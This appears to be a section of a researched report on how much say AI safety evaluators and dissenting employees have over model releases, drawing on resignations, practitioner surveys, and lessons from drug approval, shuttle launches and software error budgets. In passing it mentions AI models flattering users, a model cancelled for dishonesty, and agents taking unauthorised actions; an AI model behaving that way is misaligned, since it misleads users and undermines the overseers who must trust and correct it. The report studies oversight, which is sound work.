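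Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and called on other staff to rethink their work. His posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for a similar warning in February 2026 from Mrinank Sharma, who was leaving Anthropic's safeguards team.

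Two of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty.

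Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that the argument was new. He points to public anger about data centres, which had grown over the year, and to "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Reach is a poor guide to how much a dissenter knows. Sharma had worked on safeguards and was presumably closer to release decisions than a pretraining researcher, yet his warning reached about a hundredth as many people.

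Critics soon asked who had organised the campaign. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, noted that Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview and that three prominent advocates of AI regulation had reposted him within 15 minutes. He had also received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports work on AI risk. None of this shows much by itself, because people who work on the same problem tend to know each other and apply for the same grants.

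Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances, and it had seen an email in which the firm tried to book one of them. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he had answered, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* stresses that the investigation did not dispute what he said about the risks. If the report is right, though, he misled the public about the campaign, which makes it harder to rely on his word about things that only insiders can check.

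Coxon told Axios he had worked at Anthropic for four months, while Townhall reported less than two. Either way, he left before his shares vested at six months, so he did give up money. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

Coxon's resignation is not known to have affected any deployment either. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, and Anthropic paused general releases in November, but both decisions have other plausible explanations. Coxon had not asked for any particular model to be held back. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do. To satisfy him, executives would have had to slow the whole company. He accepted that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about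 superintelligence*.

### Who is left to object

A specialist who resigns gives up her place in the next review. Suppose 10 of a company's 40 evaluators would openly oppose a release they thought dangerous, and five of those 10 leave after losing a dispute. If a quarter of their replacements are equally outspoken, the company will have about six such evaluators. It will have fewer if managers prefer applicants who seem easier to work with, or if those who remain conclude that objecting is useless.

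OpenAI's record suggests that some internal dissent survives when dissenters resign. A year after Leike left, the Model Behavior team objected, unsuccessfully, to the flattering update of GPT-4o. In 2026, researchers reported the findings that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. It is impossible to know whether the people who left would have objected earlier or more forcefully.

Former employees can sometimes say things that current employees can't. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing the company's plans to restructure. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that some of them now worked at Anthropic. A resignation may therefore move an objector to a competitor, where they can take part in different release decisions, though their knowledge of their old employer's models soon goes out of date.

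Hubinger and Benton criticised Anthropic while they worked there, so staff can dissent publicly without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, which made it safe for junior staff to join. Their signatures also make the letter weak evidence of dissent, because some signatories had the authority to slow their own companies down.

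### Protection for people who speak up

Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a policy against retaliation. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Such channels let a specialist take a concern above her manager without resigning. They offer less protection in a small team, because a complaint about a test result that only three people have seen must come from one of them.

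California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns. It protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and update the person who made the report every month and officers and directors every quarter.

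These rules would help an evaluator who reported that her company had skipped a test its published framework required. They would probably not have helped the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update, because a flattering chatbot does not come close to meeting the legal definition of a catastrophe. Coxon worked on pretraining and took his warning to the public, and each of these facts probably put him outside the act's protection. The Google engineers objected to military work as such, which the act does not cover.

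Neither the act nor the company channels suspend a release during an investigation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its finding on cybersecurity, so an employee who complained on the day of the finding might have received her first monthly update after the launch. Protection from dismissal also does little against less visible penalties, such as leaving someone out of the next project. A third of the Google employees who signed the letter in April 2026 asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation.

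## What interviews and surveys of AI staff report

Most specialists who dislike a release neither resign nor go to the press. Researchers interview or survey them to learn how much say they have in ordinary cases. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies of "responsible AI", which covers work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

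Agreement among so many studies is less conclusive than it looks, because most of the researchers used the same method. In 106 studies they relied mainly on interviews, with 27 participants on average. They observed people at work in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in two. If people who do responsible-AI work tend to overstate how badly their employers treat it, more interview studies would repeat the error.

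Practitioners report that individual enthusiasts mostly improvised AI ethics work until about 2022. Participants in later studies more often mention dedicated posts, oversight committees and risk thresholds that a product must meet before deployment. The 26 practitioners whom Vaast interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 saw a shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But a company can create posts and committees without giving them the power to stop a deployment.

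### Whether specialists can stop a product

Specialists rarely describe such a right in interviews. The 26 industry AI ethics workers interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) had little authority over products and had to negotiate with the teams that owned them. Those in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) relied on influence and personal charisma because the formal structure gave them little support. Widder and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what they felt able to do about their ethical concerns, and titled the resulting paper *It's about power*. These accounts agree with the published rules of frontier companies, which give evaluators at most a right to be heard.

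Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) comes closest to counting how disputes end. They recruited 28 practitioners through professional networks and asked about AI systems that their organisations had abandoned, or had continued even though the practitioner thought they should be stopped. The practitioners described twelve abandoned systems and five that went ahead. One of the five extracted details from property leases. The practitioner had warned that it would invent some of the details, but the client wanted an AI product anyway.

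Respondents chose which cases to report, so five out of 17 is not an estimate of how often organisations overrule specialists. Most respondents knew of no specific process for deciding whether to build a system at all, which may be the more useful finding. By contrast, most frontier companies have written down at least some rules for going ahead.

Many small companies have no dedicated testers. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies connected with one start-up accelerator, out of 50 invited. In 19 of them, developers tested the product as a side task, and seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Giving the evaluator a veto would mean little there, because the evaluator is often the person who wants to finish the product.

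Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had left one. They were asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use and four expected a public release.

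The interviewees expected companies to hold models back to avoid helping competitors (12 interviews), to save computing power for their own research (10) or to prevent the technology from spreading (6). The main reason they gave for releasing a model was the need for money (10). These reasons had little to do with evaluators and suggest that researchers see deployment mainly as a commercial decision. But Field and colleagues asked for predictions about future models, and people might give different reasons if asked why their company had delayed its last one.

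### When specialists are consulted

Practitioners often complain that they must work to a schedule set by the model developers or the product team. Deng and colleagues found that this can leave time only for superficial checks. They also cite six studies in which leaders resisted responsible-AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. OpenAI's evaluators had a week to evaluate GPT-4o in 2024, which was an extreme example of the time pressure that practitioners often describe.

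Published rules do less to prevent late consultation of evaluators than they seem to. Amazon, for example, promises to evaluate frontier models before deployment, and its senior leaders review the report on safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, according to the policy quoted by Stelling and colleagues. A company can keep such a promise and still consult its evaluators too late. If the launch is in six weeks and a thorough evaluation takes eight, someone would have to shorten the evaluation to finish it before the launch.

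Sometimes the product team does not consult the specialists. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with well-designed procedures and a helpful governance team. After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, who immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Many staff associated responsible AI with gender and race, so in projects that involved neither, they overlooked privacy and safety.

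Like the safety board that Microsoft allegedly bypassed in India, the governance team in that organisation could only help with problems that reached it. Even OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases works only if someone recognises that a case is doubtful.

Product managers also prefer safeguards that do not delay their work. About 80% of those surveyed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice, such as taking training (43%) or asking about the limitations of the data or the model (38%). In interviews, they said they chose such practices partly because these rarely slowed development or needed approval from senior managers. Such practices can therefore be common even in companies where no specialist has ever delayed a launch.

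### What makes a concern count

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), the oldest of these studies, looked at the people who "own" ethics at technology companies and found that the best argument was often the threat of embarrassment. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful bias. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at major companies and found that the incentives of individuals and teams did not match the company's stated mission. Appeals to that mission are therefore unlikely to persuade an engineer whose bonus depends on shipping.

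More recent interviewees have had some success with legal arguments. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff made progress when they presented their work as a response to regulation or as quality control. Deng and colleagues add that regulation helps most in companies that already listen to their legal and compliance departments. Customer demand also helps. In two of the studies they reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support after customers asked for it.

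The drawback is that a concern may have no effect if it involves neither the law nor the quality of the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the pattern, since the model's dishonesty was also a commercial fault. A concern is harder to press when the model works perfectly but could help somebody make a weapon. In that case, evaluators can cite a published threshold, an argument that ethics staff have usually lacked.

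Judging by Chappidi and Singh's figures, development problems appear to be a more common reason to abandon an AI system than ethical or legal concerns. Respondents could give more than one reason for each of the 17 systems that were abandoned or that they thought should have been. They cited development problems, such as poor data or performance, for 14 systems, ethical concerns for three and legal concerns for one. The organisations abandoned all three systems that raised ethical concerns, but each also had development problems.

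Chappidi and Singh found almost the opposite in a public database of AI incidents, where 81 of 91 abandoned systems had raised ethical concerns. The difference probably comes from how cases enter the database. Companies had already deployed 85% of those systems, so users, journalists and regulators could complain about them, whereas a project that a team drops early because of bad data never makes the news. Anyone who judges specialists' influence from public scandals will therefore overestimate how often ethical objections stop a system and underestimate how often ordinary technical ones do.

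Evaluators can give a concern more weight by measuring it, but many companies are not ready to do this. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that practitioners who evaluate products based on language models want automated tests but still rely heavily on the judgement of developers, users and experts. Fourteen participants described trying to turn vague qualities, which some called "fluffy", into testable ones. OpenAI's testers faced this task in 2025, when a version of GPT-4o felt wrong to them. A score may not resolve a concern either, because 17 of the 27 start-ups in the *AlphaEval* survey had little confidence in their own evaluations.

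Staff at frontier companies can sometimes raise concerns directly with senior executives. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on accounts from a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six of them said some staff were urging senior executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. That week, Sam Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace.

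The executives may have been responding to their staff, but both had warned about AI's dangers for years. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still dissatisfied in late November and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Four days later, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases. A government-commissioned report had already described similar fears among laboratory staff in March 2024, according to Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024).

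### What happens to people who object

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

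The 82% figure is weak evidence about safety. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the figure would include somebody who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the people who evaluate frontier models. The answers about shares are more interesting, because an evaluator at a frontier company may have far more to lose than a developer elsewhere.

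The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has surveyed staff at frontier companies. Most did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder.

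Staff accounts clash most clearly with the companies' own on whistleblowing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if those people are not certain that anyone broke a rule. This protection is meant for employees who doubt their own judgement, but it can encourage them to report only if they know about it.

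Whistleblowers often suffer for speaking up. Beri and Baker (2026) found retaliation in 57–67% of the whistleblowing cases they compiled and damage to career prospects in 43–57%. Only 13% of the whistleblowers had reported anonymously. AIWI followed six named people who had raised concerns about AI. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, one still works for the same company, and one won a legal case but cannot find a job. AIWI also found sixteen cases in about a year of insiders going to journalists anonymously, perhaps because they had seen what happened to people who had spoken out openly.

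These figures exaggerate the danger of an ordinary objection, because an evaluator whose manager listens and postpones the launch never becomes a whistleblower and so appears in neither collection. The penalties evaluators are more likely to face are milder and harder to count. Deng and colleagues describe burnout, insecure jobs and coworkers who avoid responsible-AI work because other projects have more resources. Ali and colleagues found that the personal risk may be greatest for ethics workers from marginalised backgrounds.

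### How far the findings apply to frontier companies

| Source | People or companies | Where | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies | Mostly the United States and Europe | Heavy reliance on interviews |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 ethics professionals | Technology industry | Ethics work, mostly without fixed thresholds |
| Chappidi and Singh | 28 practitioners | Many industries | Respondents chose the cases |
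| *AlphaEval* | 27 companies | One accelerator's network | Mostly young companies |
| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers | Frontier companies, universities and others | Predictions about future models |
| The Irish Times | 12 employees | Four large AI developers | Interviews during a public controversy |

Much of this evidence comes from people who worked on fairness or ethics. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities probably have more influence in some ways, because their results can trigger a published rule, as the finding on OpenAI's first Astra model did. Few fairness specialists have results that can do this. But a frontier release is worth far more money than most of the products in these studies, which gives executives a stronger reason to resist delay.

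Even studies of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, include many people far from frontier releases. The 17 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) included a university researcher and a product manager in school education. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews, some with students. The researchers chose interviews partly because confidentiality makes it hard to observe red teams in companies, and they based their questions on work the participants had already published. Asking about published work helps people remember accurately, but it leaves out the tests a company keeps secret, which are often the ones that matter for a release.

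Frontier companies also have few specialists. The data firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their staff, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. In such a small group, an evaluator who described how her team lost an argument over a particular model would be easy to identify. Researchers protect participants by removing such details, but this prevents readers from comparing the account with the company's version of the same release.

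Volunteers may differ from their colleagues too. Suppose a group of companies has 400 safety staff, 100 of them dissatisfied. If half of the dissatisfied staff answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the researchers receive 50 answers from dissatisfied people and 30 from the rest. They would report that 63% are dissatisfied, although the true figure is 25%. A survey could also understate dissatisfaction, since people who fear losing their shares may avoid even an anonymous one.

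Companies can make it harder to survey their staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover how companies evaluate concerns and what stops people from raising them. Participants do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. This should make honest answers more likely, but nobody will be able to check the answers against a particular company's rules.

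## Evidence from drug approval, spaceflight and software operations

Surveys record what specialists think of their influence, but rarely what happened after a release they had doubted. Drug regulators, NASA and operators of large software services keep better records of outcomes. In all three fields, specialists have long controlled an approval step, and outsiders can sometimes check what happened after a deadline, a manager or an agreed rule affected the specialists' decision.

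### Drug reviewers and the calendar

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA's reviewers had no deadline. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more staff. In return, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance on existing treatments, and ten months for other drugs (twelve before 1997). According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

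No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines, but missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain how this affects reviewers. Everyone notices a missed deadline at once, whereas the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Once the deadline has passed, reviewers have less reason to hurry, because a late approval does not count towards the target.

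In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that this pressure might be making approvals less safe. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs later had more safety problems, such as market withdrawals and black-box warnings, the most serious warnings on American drug labels.

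The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he is right, an approval close to the deadline is weak evidence that anyone rushed.

Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He admitted mistakes that the FDA had pointed out, but said that the agency's records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised analysis, the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines from 1993 to 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so a few wrong dates could noticeably change the comparison.

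Carpenter and his new colleagues used more data in the 2012 study, starting with the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. When Congress moved the deadline for other drugs, the peak in their chance of approval moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. The deadline seems to be the only plausible explanation.

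They then compared the later history of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience:

| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

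If 5% of the other drugs later received a black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 15% of the near-deadline drugs did. But the intervals are very wide because such events are rare, so the true effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large.

A deadline may do harm even if it does not change whether a drug is approved. Reviewers usually settle the label, which lists doses and warnings, at the end of a review. In a government survey from 2003, FDA staff worried that they were rushing labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. A hurried reviewer might therefore approve the same drug as a careful one, but with a worse warning. AI evaluators who run out of time could similarly agree to a release that deserved tighter limits on access.

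Schick, Lanthier and the FDA official Clark Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study's data in *Time Enough for Safety*. After they corrected what they called clear errors and added other possible causes of safety problems, the link with deadlines was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that most easily quantified facts from a review do not predict later safety problems, and suggested that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems with current data. If so, another month with the same data would not help, though it might still help with things that are hard to quantify, such as the wording of a label.

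A later study, summarised by HealthDay, again found more safety events after approvals near the deadline, at 1.9 times the rate for other approvals. Treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so speed alone does not explain the higher rate. Reviewers probably finish easy cases early and may take until the deadline over drugs that worry them. Those worries could explain both the late approvals and the later safety events, even if the deadline itself did no harm.

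*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly avoids this difficulty by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. In the United States, Europe and three Asian countries, nearly 19% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. No formal target explains these peaks, so Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending work.

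Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. They were no more novel than other drugs, and drugs due for a decision in December, based on their application dates, were no riskier, so companies do not seem to have timed their worst drugs for a busy month. The reports are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs attract more of them, but the American result held after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size.

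Reviewers have more reason to clear a backlog by approving drugs than by rejecting them. The FDA publicises its approvals as a sign of productivity, companies and patients protest against refusals, and nobody sees the injuries a refusal prevented. An AI evaluator has much the same incentives when a launch date approaches. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush get one more review before they go on sale. They concede that hurried approvals could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too strict.

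A fixed date clearly changes when specialists decide and probably makes some of their decisions worse, though the size of that effect is disputed. The FDA's deadlines also came with funding, and its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Announcing a launch date for an AI model does not pay for more evaluators. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the FDA cut about 3,500 posts in April 2025, which leaves fewer people to meet the same deadlines.

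### The night before Challenger

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had one evening to argue against launching Challenger. NASA planned to launch on the morning of 28 January 1986, after a freezing night. The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, allowing hot gas to escape.

In a teleconference the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the reasoning. Thiokol's team left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. The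 shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt that it had to prove they would fail, and it could not. Doubts that would normally have stopped a launch were therefore no longer enough, even though the evidence was the same. AI safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

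The engineers' case could have been stronger. Much of the discussion concerned flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and these included warm days as well as cold ones. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also counted the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four colder flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be

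(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This would not have proved that Challenger would explode, but it would have been much harder to dismiss. The engineers understood the danger, yet they did not present the comparison that showed it most clearly.

The people with the final say also did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Several levels of management had to approve the flight, but the upper levels received only the lower levels' conclusion. The extra approvals therefore added little protection, as in the earlier example of reviewers who follow the same report.

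Trouble with the joint had begun years before. According to the commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In her book on the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan puts less weight on managers' misconduct. She argues that engineers and managers together came to see O-ring damage as normal because each damaged shuttle had returned safely, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Her explanation weakens the case for relying on specialists, since the engineers themselves had accepted some of the earlier flights. An AI company could get used to small unauthorised actions by its agents in the same way.

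### An authority outside the programme

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged a wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators found that engineers had again been required to prove that the situation was unsafe.

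The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003), reproduced by Spaceflight Now, called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. The authority would set technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or costs.

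The power over waivers matters because a programme that can waive its own standards can come to accept a fault one flight at a time, as NASA did with O-ring damage. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA's shuttle budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s, and safety engineers paid by the programme would have had to compete with it for what was left. *Organizational Structure*, a chapter of NASA's follow-up to the report, acknowledged that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

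NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer and later changed how that authority worked. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

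Griffin overruled these specialists in 2006 despite their separate reporting line. But the reporting line ensured that he knew what they thought and took responsibility openly, unlike the officials who launched Challenger. He may also have been right about the risk, although one safe flight is weak evidence.

The later safety record does not show whether the reform worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. If the risk per flight had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so better engineering, rather than the reform, could explain any improvement.

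An AI company would find it harder than NASA did to fund evaluators independently of the product they evaluate. NASA's headquarters could pay engineers from public funds that did not depend on launching a particular shuttle on time. At an AI company, sales and investors usually pay for both the model and its evaluators. The company can still give evaluators a budget that the head of research cannot cut, and have them report to someone who is not responsible for the launch. However, evaluators who rarely work with the developers may learn about problems late.

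### Limits agreed before the launch

Reliability engineers at software companies make far more frequent decisions about much smaller dangers. Developers want to release new features, but each change may break the service. According to Romain's *Error Budgets*, the two groups traditionally have different goals, and either negotiate for hours or ask a manager who has goals of his own. At Google, they instead agree on a measure in advance.

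The company first sets a target for the service, such as being available 99.9% of the time. Over a 30-day month, that target allows 43.2 minutes of failure, which is the service's error budget. A target of 99.99% would allow only 4.32 minutes. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that the target is not 100% because each further improvement costs much more than the last and benefits users less.

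If one faulty release takes the service down for 20 minutes and another for 15, the team has 8.2 minutes left in its downtime budget. It may release again, but another ten-minute failure would use up the budget, and the developers would have to stop releasing features and work on reliability. They therefore have their own reason to test the next version more carefully or offer it to a few users first.

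*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for an imaginary game service at Google. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent fixes and security updates. The policy gives the team permission to concentrate on reliability, and Thurgood stresses that the halt is not a punishment.

The agreement gives engineers power because they don't have to win an argument about the next launch. Engineers at Thiokol had to prove that one flight would fail, whereas a reliability engineer only has to show how many minutes the service has already lost. She also doesn't have to be brave or well liked, since the developers accepted the rule before they knew whose release it would delay. But if 30 minutes of the budget remain, she can't use the rule to stop a new release that makes her uneasy.

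Managers can still make exceptions. Under Thurgood's policy, a team may keep working on new features if a company-wide network fault caused the outage, and the chief technology officer settles disputes over the calculation or the response. Under an escalation policy described by Google Cloud, reliability engineers block releases once the 30-day budget is used up and nobody has found the root cause. Someone therefore has to judge whether a proposed explanation is the root cause, and that judgement can determine whether a launch goes ahead.

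Strict enforcement can also halt releases for weeks. If an outage uses up the whole month's budget in one day, that day stays in the 30-day calculation for a month, and the freeze lasts just as long. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that this "may not be acceptable" in practice, and suggests at least releasing much less often. Such flexibility is reasonable, but if a manager grants an exception every month, the limit becomes merely advisory again.

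Many companies may not get even that far. youngju.dev's *SLO and Error Budget Execution Manual* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says that most organisations display the target on a dashboard but don't let it influence anything, though this is one engineer's impression. Google's guides are by people who promote the method, and they explain how it should work without measuring how often managers override it. The evidence that error budgets shift power is therefore weaker than the evidence that deadlines shift drug approvals.

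### What carries over to AI companies

The findings about deadlines probably carry over best, because they have more to do with time pressure than with drugs. A company could schedule a launch for a set number of days after evaluators receive the final version, so that a late model would delay the launch instead of shortening the tests. It could also wait a week after a hurried approval before releasing the model to the public. Neither measure would have helped with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because OpenAI had no launch date to meet.

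Separate reporting lines address a different weakness, which is that objections can get lost before they reach senior executives. An evaluator's direct access to the chief executive or the board may matter more here than her rank. NASA's experience in 2006 suggests that executives will sometimes hear an objection in full and go ahead anyway. Hearing the objection is still better than deciding without it, especially if the company records it.

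Agreed limits should work for AI faults that are frequent, measurable and tolerable in small numbers. For instance, a company might accept 20 minor unauthorised actions in every million tasks its agents perform, and stop adding new abilities if the number went higher. The limit would cover only the kinds of fault that the company had thought to count. It would not suit catastrophes, because even one is unacceptable and the company cannot wait for the limit to be exceeded before it acts.

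Rare failures also make a limit hard to check in advance. If a model fails at random on one in 10,000 tasks, evaluators need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Software operators can learn their failure rates from millions of ordinary requests, and drug regulators can follow patients for years. In the study summarised by HealthDay, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, during which an AI company may have replaced a model several times.

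An AI model also changes more often than a drug or a spacecraft. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, and the shuttle flew for 30 years with much the same design, but an AI model can change within weeks. The 30,000 tasks would then have to be repeated, at least for the abilities that had changed.

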